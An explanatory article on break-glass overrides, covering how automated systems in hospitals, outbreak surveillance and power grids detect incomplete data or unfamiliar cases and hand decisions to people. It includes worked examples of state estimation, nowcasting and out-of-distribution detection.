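# Break-glass overrides: how automated crisis systems hand decisions to people when data are incomplete

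## What a break-glass override is and how it works

A break-glass override is a planned and recorded departure from an automated system's normal operation or access rules in an emergency. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may use one to open a record that the computer would normally block. Automated systems in public health, power grids and transport can also be overridden. When the data are incomplete or the case is unlike those the developers prepared the system for, a person takes over a decision that the system usually makes.

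In a hypothetical case, a regional health agency runs a system that collects positive tests for a gut infection from 40 laboratories every night. About 60 positives a night is normal. If there are 100 or more, the system alerts every hospital in the region without waiting for approval. It uses a simple counting rule, with no machine learning. One night, a network fault cuts off 20 of the laboratories. The region has 120 new positives, but only 60 reach the system, so the count looks normal.

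Before comparing the count with the alert level, the system checks how many laboratories have reported. If fewer than 32 of the 40 (80 per cent) have done so, it stops deciding alone. That condition is the *trigger*, and 80 per cent is its *threshold*. The system then enters a *fallback state*, which is whatever it does until someone else has control. In this case, it keeps the previous day's alert level in force, marks the count as incomplete and sends no all-clear. Meanwhile, it pages the epidemiologist on duty. The *handover* is the transfer of the decision to her, including the time it takes. Here, she needs 25 minutes to log in, read the list of missing laboratories and accept the decision.

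She phones the three largest of them, hears that all three have far more positives than usual, and issues the alert herself. The system records when the trigger fired, which reports were missing, who took over, what she decided and why. Automatic alerts stay off even after the network recovers. Two days later, once the late reports have arrived, she compares the recalculated counts with her own and switches the alerts back on.

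Some designs add a *reasoning layer* between the trigger and the person. This second automated component, such as a rule set or a language model, examines the flagged case first and sometimes settles it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The glass in "break-glass" is the pane over a fire alarm, according to *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018). *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) compares it to the barrier in front of a fire extinguisher or a hospital's crash cart, the trolley that carries resuscitation equipment. People can get in without a key, and the broken pane shows afterwards that someone did.

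The small green box beside some magnetically locked doors is a closer physical analogy than a fire alarm, because breaking it overrides an automatic device that is in the way rather than calling for help. The University of Manchester's *Fire Safety* (2007) explains that people leaving a building in an emergency can use the box to release the magnet on a door or turnstile if the mechanism has failed in the locked position.

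Computer security researchers had the idea of a break-glass override by about 2000, when Povey published a paper on emergencies in which a user may need to exceed normal privileges. Tasali and colleagues count it among the earliest papers on the idea. In 2004, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee published *Break-Glass*, a white paper from industry associations. It described break-glass for a narrow purpose, letting operators into a medical system when the normal login fails or they cannot complete it.

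A hospital in Porto soon gave the phrase a wider meaning. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes a records system that more than 500 doctors there used every day. A doctor could log in and still lack permission to see, for example, a patient's HIV results. The break-glass design lets the doctor see them anyway. The system displays a warning and freezes until the doctor either backs out or picks a reason. If the doctor picks a reason, the system notifies the responsible superior and logs everything that follows. Previously, doctors walked into the medical records room and read whatever was there, and they faced punishment only if somebody saw them and found it suspicious.

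The hospital had not fully put the design into use when Ferreira and colleagues wrote about it. It later applied a break-glass override to genetic reports, and *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, reports that users without normal permission went ahead in 208 of 385 attempts. The term's meaning has been fairly stable since. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design for a card that patients carry, describes break-the-glass as an established concept in which a clinician may override access controls in a true emergency but must justify doing so, and the system logs the access for later review.

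Tasali and colleagues point out that the Porto design let users enter the emergency state but gave them no way to leave it and return control. They propose that users should also "fix the glass", with the emergency session lasting until a clinician declares it over.

### Four kinds of override

All of these hospital systems enforce permission rules. None uses machine learning or makes decisions about patients that a person then takes over. That is one reason to be careful with the word "override". It covers at least four different acts, and the outbreak agency could see all of them in a single week.

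Suppose the epidemiologist needs the names and addresses of infected patients, which her account does not normally show. She breaks the glass, as a Porto doctor would, and *unlocks restricted access*. This sets aside a rule about who may see what, and the computer has made no judgement about the outbreak for her to override.

On another day the system sends out an alert, but she knows that one laboratory submitted its results twice, so she withdraws the alert. This is *overruling a machine*, in which a person replaces a decision that the system reached in the normal way.

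Later in the week, a software error makes the system send the same alert every minute, so she shuts it down. An *emergency stop* like this only has to end the alerts, and she doesn't need to make a better decision than the system about the infection.

On the night of the network fault, by contrast, nobody at the agency had noticed anything wrong. The system detected that its data could not support a decision and passed the decision to her. This is *a machine giving up a decision*, and it depends on a mechanism that none of the other acts needs.

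The EU's AI Act treats overruling a system and stopping it as separate powers. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, which the European Commission has put online, has one clause on the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" a high-risk system's output and another on the ability to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A person uses either power when they already have some reason to step in. When a machine hands over a decision, the automation has to detect the problem before any person knows about it.

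A system in difficulty will not necessarily hand the decision to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that covers systems with and without AI, lists the belief that it will among several flawed assumptions about oversight. A system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway, particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for deferring the decision or escalating it to a person. Designers must attach a trigger to the uncertainty score for it to have any effect.

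### Incomplete data and unfamiliar situations

A trigger must detect two different conditions. The first is *incomplete data*, which means inputs that are missing, out of date or too contradictory to support the decision. EDPS gives the example of an automated welfare system that finds income records in conflict with the income a claimant has declared. Every field may contain a figure, but the system still has no sound basis for choosing between the conflicting figures. EDPS advises that the system should alert a human operator and, when necessary, transfer control.

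An *unfamiliar situation* is one unlike the cases developers used to train or test the model, even if every input is present. In 2016, Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. EDPS attributes the failure to unusual lighting and an atypical obstacle, and says the training data had too few examples of such conditions.

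The distinction affects how to detect the problem and how to fix it. A check that only counts inputs would not have flagged the picture of the truck. A caseworker can often settle the welfare claim by asking for a payslip, but more pictures of the same kind would probably not have helped the car much, because the weakness was in how the model interpreted them.

Unfamiliar situations are also harder to spot from outside the system. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, an analysis of AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write that a system without adequate rules for the conditions it meets may fail to act, revert to brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. Operators are sure to notice only the erratic behaviour. A system that repeats an earlier response, for example, can appear to be working for a while.

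### Two ways to get the trigger wrong

*Over-triggering* means requesting help when the system could have decided well enough, or more often than people can answer. *Under-triggering* means failing to request help when the data or the model cannot support the decision. With the outbreak system as the example, the possibilities are these:

| | The system decides alone | The system requests a human decision |
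|---|---|---|
| **Data and model can support the decision** | Normal operation: all 40 laboratories report and the system applies its rule | Over-triggering: one small laboratory is late and the system wakes the epidemiologist |
| **Data or model cannot support the decision** | Under-triggering: 20 laboratories are missing and the system treats the night as ordinary | Justified handover: 20 laboratories are missing and the epidemiologist decides |

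Raising the threshold catches more faults but also pages people more often when nothing is wrong. At 95 per cent, the system would page someone whenever three of the 40 laboratories were late, which in a real network might be most nights. At 50 per cent, it would have missed the network fault, because exactly half the laboratories had reported and the trigger fires only below the threshold.

The table covers each decision separately, so it leaves out part of the problem of over-triggering. Ten requests in an hour may all belong in the bottom right-hand cell and still be too many for one epidemiologist to handle.

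Sharma and Pursiainen use the terms errors of omission and commission for systems that fail to act when they should or act inappropriately. These terms describe what the system does in the world, while over- and under-triggering describe whether it brings in a person. Under-triggering can produce either error. If results from 20 laboratories are missing, the agency sends no alert during an outbreak. It may also send an alert that no hospital needs because one laboratory's results were counted twice.

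### In the loop and on the loop

The damage from a missed trigger depends partly on people's role during normal operation. In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In a *human-on-the-loop* arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen call this the crucial distinction among their modes of oversight, because approval is part of the decision, while a supervisor only has the option to intervene.

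Sharma and Pursiainen match the modes to tasks. Restoring service after a failure should wait for human approval, since a mistake could cause major physical or social harm. Predictive maintenance can run under supervision. They accept full automation, with built-in safeguards, for balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow to take part. They also describe people *in command*, who set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which everything else operates. At the outbreak agency, this would be whoever chose the 80 per cent figure. The scheme is derived from regulation, technical standards and research on crisis management, so it is best read as a reasoned proposal for dividing the work.

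A break-glass override moves a person from on the loop to in the loop for one decision. On an ordinary night the epidemiologist is only loosely on the loop, since she may well be asleep. After the trigger fires, the system issues no alert or all-clear until she has decided. She leaves the loop when control returns to the system. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems in critical infrastructure to need this kind of switching. They cite ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on controllability that emphasises transfer of control and reaction to uncertainty. They conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

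### The power to override and the means to carry on

Formal authority to override an automated decision may be of little use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These obstacles were organizational and did not depend on whether the algorithm used machine learning.

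Removing such obstacles would let people use the override, but it would not guarantee that the work continues once they do. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian newspaper, distinguishes "human override", a person's ability to stop or overrule the machine, from "operational fallback", the organisation's ability to perform its essential mission afterwards. If operators no longer practise the task by hand, or have lost their other sources of information, switching the system off may only take away something they depend on.

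The epidemiologist could act because she had the laboratories' phone numbers and knew roughly what a normal night looked like. If the agency had let the phone list go out of date, she would still have had full authority over the alert, but no count to base her decision on.

US health-data law offers a partial parallel. The eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), part of the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), requires a procedure for obtaining necessary patient data during an emergency. A separate clause requires a plan for continuing critical business processes in "emergency mode", but this covers only processes that protect the security of the data, not patient care in general. Neither clause deals with automated decisions. An organisation has to meet both requirements, and a way into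 the records does not count as a plan for running without the usual systems.

The Mail & Guardian article recommends that organisations that rely on AI reduce a system's authority in stages as its data worsen, and rehearse working this way. A control room would occasionally work with part of its AI unavailable, so that operators learn which decisions become slower, which need extra approval and which operations they have to suspend.

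## How a system checks whether its data are complete

The outbreak agency's trigger counts the laboratories that have reported, which shows whether the data are present. A more careful system would also check whether each value is recent, physically possible and consistent with other values. The checks make most sense in that order, since comparing two counts is of little use if one of them is a day old.

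It can be hard to tell whether a value is missing, because some databases store a blank as a zero. A laboratory that found no infections then looks the same as one whose connection has failed. One remedy is to have every laboratory send a nightly message even when it has nothing to report, so that a missing message always means a fault.

A value can also be present but old. If a laboratory's computer sends Monday's file again on Tuesday, the agency still receives 40 files from 40 laboratories. That file's arrival time also looks normal, so the system has to check when the laboratory did the tests.

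Range checks catch impossible values, such as 350 positives from 300 tests. They need care in a crisis, when real values can be extreme. If the agency treated any count more than ten times a laboratory's average as a typing error and deleted it, it might delete the first sign of a large outbreak. Flagging the count for someone to look at would be safer.

Consistency checks look for values that are plausible on their own but contradict each other. For example, a laboratory that serves a single hospital might report 30 positives while the hospital's own list shows 3.

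Grid operators run similar checks on their meters. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, lists readings outside a set range, readings that have not updated in time and readings entered by hand in place of automatic ones in its *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020). *Linear State Estimator Deployment for Real-Time Power System Monitoring* (Silva-Saravia, Nath and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at American Electric Power, a US utility, that receives readings from 533 devices 30 times a second. Its software runs six validation routines that check for problems such as failed communications, out-of-range values and clocks that have drifted apart. The software attaches a quality flag to the data and can replace a bad value. The flag should stay with the replacement so that later programs don't mistake it for a measurement.

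### Inferring the state of a power grid

Consistency checks work especially well on a power grid because physical laws connect the readings. Engineers use those laws in *state estimation*, which infers the condition of the whole grid from imperfect meter readings. Its equations come from physics and a model of the network, so it does not depend on machine learning.

The grid's *state* is the voltage at every bus, which is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Each voltage has a size and a phase angle, which describes the timing of its wave relative to a reference. These voltages and the electrical properties of the lines are enough to calculate every flow on the grid.

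Anjan Bose recounts the method's origin in his foreword to *Experiences on Use of State Estimator in Power System Operations*, edited by Vinnakota and Nuthalapati (2024). In the mid-1960s, engineers tried to feed live measurements into the equations they already used to calculate power flows, but the computer could not reach a solution. The readings contained small errors, so no set of voltages matched all of them exactly. Bose credits Fred Schweppe of MIT with realising this. The remedy was to find the voltages that best fit the readings.

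The measurement model is:

z = h(x) + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, h is the set of equations that gives the readings perfect meters would produce in that state, and e is the measurement error. *Weighted least squares* chooses the x that minimises:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

The difference between a reading and its calculated value is the *residual*. The formula squares each residual and divides the result by the variance of that meter's error, σᵢ², so more accurate meters get more weight.

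The formula can also handle a missing reading. *Spectral Initialization and Certification for Power System Angle Estimation* (2026) describes the standard convention, which is to keep the reading's place in the list and treat its error variance as infinite. Its weight is then zero, so it drops out of the sum. But the sum doesn't show how many readings can drop out before the answer becomes meaningless, so engineers need a separate test for that.

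### A junction with three meters

Suppose one line brings power into a junction and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 MW and 25 MW out, each with a standard error of 2 MW. Nothing is stored or lost at the junction, so the flow in must equal the total flow out.

The only unknowns are the two outgoing flows, because their sum gives the incoming flow. The *observability* test checks whether the available meters are enough to determine the unknowns uniquely. Each row of a matrix H shows how one reading depends on the unknowns. The row for the incoming meter is (1, 1), and the rows for the outgoing meters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix has rank 2, meaning that it contains two independent pieces of information. Its rank equals the number of unknowns, so the junction is observable.

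The readings, however, leave 15 MW unaccounted for. Because the meters are equally accurate, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly and estimates 95 MW in, and 65 and 30 MW out. Each estimate is 5 MW from its reading, so J is 3 × 5²/4 = 18.75. Dividing the squared imbalance by its variance, which is the sum of the three meters' variances, gives the same figure: 15²/(4 + 4 + 4) = 18.75.

The *chi-square test* then compares J with the values that ordinary measurement error would produce. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) gives the rule for suspecting bad data, which is that J reaches the tabulated limit for the chosen probability. With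 3 − 2 = 1 degree of freedom, the 99 per cent limit is 6.63. J is 18.75, so the system flags the data.

The limit, which corresponds to an imbalance of about 9 MW, involves the same trade-off as the agency's 80 per cent threshold. A meter that reads 5 MW too high would have only about a 13 per cent chance of being detected on each run, while healthy meters would fail the test 1 per cent of the time. Silva-Saravia and colleagues describe conventional estimators as producing one snapshot a minute, which at this junction would mean about 14 false alarms a day. A designer could have the system raise an alarm only after three failures in a row, but the operator would then learn of a real fault two minutes later.

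The test also cannot show which meter is wrong. The incoming meter might read 15 MW too high, or either outgoing meter might read 15 MW too low. Engineers usually identify the faulty meter with the *largest normalised residual* test, which divides each meter's residual by the spread expected from ordinary error and flags the meter with the largest result. Here the result is 4.33 for all three meters, so this test cannot identify the faulty one either.

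The error may be in the network model rather than in a meter. For example, the model might list a third outgoing line as switched off when it is carrying 15 MW. *pandapower* (2017), which describes an open-source tool for grid analysis, notes that the chi-square test also detects mismatches between the assumed network and the measurements. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013), a tutorial on the mathematics, says that such errors are easier to detect than to identify.

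With an extra meter, the software can identify the faulty reading. Suppose a second meter on the incoming line reads 86 MW. J is now 30.9, above the limit of 9.21 for two degrees of freedom, and the meter reading 100 MW has the largest normalised residual, at 5.6. The next largest is 3.5. The software removes the 100 MW reading and solves again. J falls to 0.08, and the new estimates are close to 86, 60 and 25 MW. The pandapower tool automates this cycle, removing the reading with the largest normalised residual each time until the data pass the test or it can remove no more.

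### Losing meters

When readings are removed or lost to a fault, the system can lose its ability to detect errors in the rest. With only two of the original three meters working, simple arithmetic still gives all the flows. If the incoming meter fails, for example, the flow in is 60 + 25 = 85 MW. But there is no third reading to check the other two against, so the estimates always fit perfectly, J is always zero and the chi-square test has no degrees of freedom. If the 60 MW meter had stuck at that value an hour earlier, the operator would see no sign of the fault.

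| Meters working at the junction | Can the system calculate all the flows? | What happens if one reading is badly wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Four (two on the incoming line) | Yes | The system detects it, and can identify it if it comes from an incoming meter |
| Three (one on each line) | Yes | The system detects it but cannot identify it |
| Two (on different lines) | Yes | The system cannot detect it |
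| One | No | The system cannot detect it |

Engineers call a reading *critical* if the grid becomes unobservable without it. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* describes such a reading as one operators can only trust "blindly". *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) extends the idea to groups of readings. With a critical pair, the grid stays observable if either reading is lost, but not if both are. A residual test can detect an error in the pair but can't identify which reading is wrong. Any two of the original three meters form such a pair.

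A break-glass trigger that fires only when the flows become impossible to calculate would fire when only one meter is still working. By then, the operator may already have spent hours relying on figures that nobody could check. The system could instead warn the operator when two meters are still working, because the flows can then be calculated but no longer checked for errors.

The observability test works the same way on a real grid, but with more unknowns. Engineers often use a simplified model in which power flows depend only on differences between phase angles, so one bus serves as the reference. *Observability Analysis for Large-Scale Power Systems Using Factor Graphs* (2019) explains that the matrix for n buses must therefore have rank n − 1. If the rank is lower, the software looks for *observable islands*, parts of the grid that it can still solve separately. Passing the test means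 only that the equations have a unique solution, so the estimate may still be poor.

This makes a percentage a weak measure of completeness. Suppose 970 of a grid's 1,000 meters are working, which easily passes the agency's 80 per cent rule. Sou and colleagues cite a result that the whole grid still becomes unobservable if the missing meters include all those on a set of lines that divides it in two, and all those measuring power entering or leaving at the ends of those lines. Losing thirty meters around one city might be enough to cause this. A similar problem could arise with laboratories if the eight that the agency's rule allows to be missing all served the town where an outbreak had begun.

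Operators can fill gaps with *pseudo-measurements*, such as demand forecasts or scheduled generation, and give them a large variance so that real readings outweigh them. Where there are no real readings, however, the estimate will follow the forecast no matter how little weight it has. This is reasonable in normal conditions, but during a storm that has cut off both the meters and the customers, the system may fill the gap with demand that no longer exists.

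AEP's software repeats its observability analysis whenever the network layout or the availability of measurements changes. It also calculates voltages at substations without a measuring device, using readings from the other end of a line. In one part of AEP's network, 14 of 30 substations at the highest voltage had devices and the software could estimate voltages at 12 more, which raised coverage from 47 to 87 per cent. These figures measure coverage, not the accuracy of the estimates for those 12 substations. Silva-Saravia and several co-authors work for the company that supplied the software.

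They also say AEP's estimator has the advantage of always producing an answer. Conventional estimators work by repeated approximation and sometimes fail to reach a solution, particularly when the grid is under stress. According to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati's preface, grid operations almost stop without a valid solution, and control centres often try to keep the estimator's downtime below 20 minutes. However, operators can easily tell when an estimator fails to reach a solution. If it always produces one, they have to rely more on its other checks to detect a bad answer.

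### Partial counts in an outbreak

Epidemiologists often have a record of how late reports usually are, although they can't use the laws of physics to work out what tonight's total should be. The *reporting delay* is the time between an event, such as the start of a patient's symptoms, and its appearance in the official data. People wait before seeing a doctor, laboratories take time to process samples, and local offices pass results up through several levels. *Nowcast-It*, which presents tools for correcting these delays, puts them at several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS.

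As a result, the most recent figures are nearly always too low, even when every computer is working. *Nowcasting* corrects them by estimating the current number of cases from partial reports. In the simplest version, the analyst divides the number of cases reported so far by the share usually reported by that point.

Suppose 300 cases have been reported so far this week, and 40 per cent of a week's cases are normally reported by this point. The estimated full count is 300 / 0.4 = 750. If last week's full count was 600, cases have risen by an estimated 25 per cent, even though the raw count is half of last week's total. An automated system using the raw count might stand down hospital staff just before they were needed.

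Germany tied policy to a figure of this kind in November 2021. It set thresholds for restrictions at 3, 6 and 9 COVID-19 hospitalizations per 100,000 people over seven days, and applied them to the first published value without correcting for late reports. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, found that this value included only 50 to 60 per cent of the hospitalizations eventually reported. The share was above 75 per cent in Bremen but below 50 per cent in Saxony, so a first value of 3 would typically end up below 4 in Bremen and above 6, the next threshold, in Saxony.

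Wolffram and colleagues compared eight nowcasting models in real time between November 2021 and April 2022. They registered their evaluation plan in advance, which makes the results more convincing than those from a test on old data. Most models reduced the error in the uncorrected figures by roughly 80 per cent, but nearly all their uncertainty ranges were too narrow and most estimates were slightly low. One likely reason is that most teams ignored delays longer than about 40 days, although more than 3 per cent of hospitalizations were still missing after 70 days.

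A system can use the incomplete reports from recent days, or discard them and forecast those days from older data. *An application of nowcasting methods* compared these approaches on norovirus cases in England during the winter of 2023/24 and found that models using the partial reports did better, though their performance could suffer when reporting was inconsistent.

### When the delay itself changes

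That weakness matters most in a crisis. Suppose laboratories are so busy that only 25 per cent of reports have arrived by the usual point, instead of 40 per cent. The 300 cases received now represent 1,200. The system still divides by 0.4 and estimates 750, so it shows a 25 per cent rise from 600 when cases have doubled.

In mid-November 2021, Saxony's hospitals were overwhelmed, which disrupted reporting, and the share of hospitalizations reported promptly fell rather suddenly. Wolffram and colleagues show that the combined nowcast of 22 November was too low because most of the models still used the old pattern of delay. The researchers knew at the time that the Saxon figures were probably unreliable and put a warning on their website, but an automated system reading only the nowcasts would have received no signal to stop.

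In January 2022, Bremen removed a number of hospitalizations from its records, presumably because they had been entered by mistake, and earlier nowcasts turned out to be too high. After the Easter weekend that year, unusually low reporting made the national nowcast too low. One model then produced an enormous uncertainty range for Lower Saxony, which distorted the average of all the models but barely changed their median. This is a practical reason to use medians when one model may fail.

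Gradual changes are easier to handle. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, found that the average delay between symptoms and reporting rose from 5.4 days in the 11th week of 2020 to 8.9 days in the 15th. They also tested several models on artificial data in which the delay changed over time. When a model assumed a constant delay, its 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the true number only 53 per cent of the time. Allowing the trend in the delay to change every two weeks raised this to 95 per cent. On real Bavarian data, a version of the flexible model reached 82 per cent, so the artificial test somewhat overstated the model's reliability.

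All of these models still have difficulty with sudden changes close to the present. An agency that sees a count of 300 cannot tell from the count alone whether there were 750 cases with normal reporting or 1,200 with slow reporting. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they did not publish estimates for the most recent two days because so few reports were available.

From August 2020, New York City's health department checked the delays in reports that had arrived during the latest week, according to *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*. If the slowest tenth had taken more than 14 days, its model used three weeks of data instead of two. The department also suppressed estimates for samples collected at weekends, because the model did not adjust for the day of the week. In both cases, a measurable feature of the data changed what the system did, much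 as a trigger would.

A report stuck in a laboratory's queue has no recorded delay until it arrives, so an agency can't rely on delays alone. It also needs some evidence from outside the stream of reports, such as the number of samples waiting for testing or a phone call like the epidemiologist's, and it needs to know about planned changes in testing. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* describes how new laboratories opened and the requirements for confirming a test increased during the outbreak, which made past delays a poorer guide to current ones.

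### Missing tests in clinical models

When an input is missing, a model that predicts an individual patient's outcome can either fill in a likely value, a method called *imputation*, or make no prediction.

The Bavarian researchers had a usable date for the start of symptoms in only 13,071 of the 29,246 cases they analysed. They imputed the other dates from the patient's age and the week and weekday of the report, drawing each date at random from the range of likely delays so that the results kept a realistic spread. The method assumes that patients with a missing date had the same delays as patients who were similar in those respects and had a recorded date. Günther and colleagues point out that this assumption could be false, because some of the patients without a date may have had no symptoms. They repeated the analysis without such patients and found the results fairly stable.

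The same assumption is often doubtful in a hospital, where tests are missing for a reason. A hypothetical model estimates whether a patient will deteriorate within a day, partly from blood lactate, which tends to rise when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors order the lactate test mainly for patients they are worried about. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the test, and 40 of those (20 per cent) deteriorate. Of the 800 without a test, 16 (2 per cent) deteriorate.

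A missing test is informative because it reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient looked well. If the hospital fills each gap with the average result from tested patients, it makes 800 mostly healthy people look ill. The developers could instead give the model an extra input that records whether a result exists. The model would then learn that patients without a result are usually at low risk, and its predictions on an ordinary day would probably improve.

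But suppose the laboratory's analyser breaks down, so doctors order the test for the same 200 patients and no results come back. The model treats them like everyone else without a result and may put their risk near 2 per cent, when it is really 20 per cent. It is wrong for the same reason as the nowcasts for Saxony, because it relies on a pattern of missing data that the emergency has changed. The hospital can reduce the danger by keeping separate records of whether a doctor ordered the test and whether the result has arrived. A sudden rise in ordered tests without results would also be a sensible trigger.

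A system that declines to predict whenever any input is missing avoids inventing values, but it may decline too often to be useful. If a model has 20 inputs and each is missing independently for 5 per cent of patients, only 36 per cent of patients have a complete set. The system would pass nearly two-thirds of its cases to doctors, many of them because of a missing value that would not have changed the prediction.

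A better rule is to decline only when the missing value could change the decision. The system can test this by running the model several times with different plausible lactate values. Suppose the hospital calls a doctor when the estimated risk reaches 10 per cent. If the estimates run from 3 to 6 per cent, the missing value wouldn't change the decision and the system can continue. If they run from 4 to 22 per cent, it should request the test, or a doctor's decision if there is no time to wait. The values used must suit the patient. If a doctor ordered the test but the analyser broke, they should come from patients whose doctors were also worried enough to order it.

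## How a model measures its own uncertainty and when it should hand over

The hospital's rule for missing lactate results works only if the model's risk estimates are roughly right. These estimates can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar case, even when every input is present, recent and plausible. Researchers call the search for unfamiliar cases *out-of-distribution detection*, where the distribution is the range of cases that the training data came from.

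Suppose another hospital uses a neural network to sort chest X-rays into three groups: healthy, pneumonia and heart failure. The network receives an X-ray of a collapsed lung, a condition the developers never included. The image is sharp and the file is complete, so no data check flags it, and the network will still put it into one of the three groups. To hand the case to a doctor, the system needs a score that distinguishes this answer from an ordinary one.

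### Predicted probability

The simplest score is the probability that the network gives its own answer. The network first calculates a raw number, or *logit*, for each group. Suppose an X-ray's logits are 5 for pneumonia, 2 for heart failure and 1 for healthy. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each logit and dividing by the total. For pneumonia this gives:

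e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94

A trigger could fire whenever the highest probability is below 90 per cent, so the system would decide this case alone.

That is reasonable if the probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that about 94 per cent of the X-rays with a score of 94 per cent really show pneumonia. Developers can check and correct the scores against known diagnoses, but only for the kinds of case they already have.

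The three probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left for a condition outside those three, such as a collapsed lung. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model that has learned only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. The probability shows which known group fits best, and Li and colleagues argue that this is a different question from whether the case belongs to any known group.

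A familiar case can also have a low confidence score because it is ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image models, show several objects, so more than one label could be right. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones only slightly better than guessing. An X-ray showing both pneumonia and heart failure could likewise be mistaken for an unfamiliar case.

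A model can assign higher probabilities to its labels for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of human gallbladder surgery, then tested it on pictures of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. Among pictures the network labelled "grasper", its average probability was 79 per cent for those from the original source and 94 per cent for the unfamiliar ones. A threshold between those figures would tend to hand the familiar pictures to a person and leave the unfamiliar ones with the network.

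### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train several networks, called an *ensemble*, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The outputs should match where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia rather than heart failure. For one X-ray, all four give 50 per cent. For another, two give 99 per cent and two give 1 per cent. The average is 50 per cent both times, but all four networks rate the first image as ambiguous, while their predictions for the second conflict.

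*Entropy* can tell these apart. It measures uncertainty in bits, so an even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1 and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The measure of disagreement is:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The first X-ray scores 1 − 1 = 0. The second scores 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Researchers call this quantity *epistemic* uncertainty because more data could reduce it. They call the ambiguity that remains in the case itself *aleatoric* uncertainty.

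This method can fail because networks trained on the same data may learn the same mistaken shortcut. If all four respond to white patches and little else, they could agree on a wrong answer for the collapsed lung. More data of the familiar kind may make this worse. Li and colleagues trained the final layer of a network to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of models that would fit the data. As they added training data, that range narrowed and the model became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. With unlimited data, the models would agree on every case, including unfamiliar ones.

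Ensembles also take more computing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of detection methods, concludes that ensembles and similar approximations are not good enough for most safety-critical systems in live operation, but are suitable for testing before release and for systems with less demanding safety requirements.

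### Distance from the training data

A distance score disregards how sure the network is and measures how far the new case lies from the training cases. Before it calculates the logits, the network reduces each image to a list of numbers called *features*. Developers record the average features of each group and how much they vary. For a new image, the system then calculates the *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest group. The squared distance is:

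D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the new image's features, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how the features vary, separately and together. If the features vary independently, the formula squares each difference, divides it by that feature's variance, and adds up the results, much as J did for the grid's meters. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the new image differs from the average by 3 on each. The first adds 9 to the total and the second only 0.09, because a difference of 3 is ordinary for a feature that varies so much. A simpler alternative, *nearest-neighbour* distance, is the average distance from the new image to the few most similar training cases.

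Both versions assume that an unfamiliar case will have unusual features. Li and colleagues tested this with a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks. That task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs barely better than guessing. The X-ray network could fail in the same way. Pneumonia and heart failure usually add white areas to the image, but a collapsed lung leaves a dark area, so the network might give it features close to those of a healthy chest.

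The opposite mistake is to flag a difference that doesn't matter. If the hospital buys an X-ray machine that produces slightly darker pictures, every patient's distance may rise even though the network still classifies the pictures correctly. Researchers call this a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. The arrival of a new kind of case, such as the collapsed lung, is a *semantic shift*. Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that unfamiliar situations are unsafe, since a system can still handle them safely.

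### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers and the rate at which such sets will contain the right one. It can be added to any of the scores above, including a poor one.

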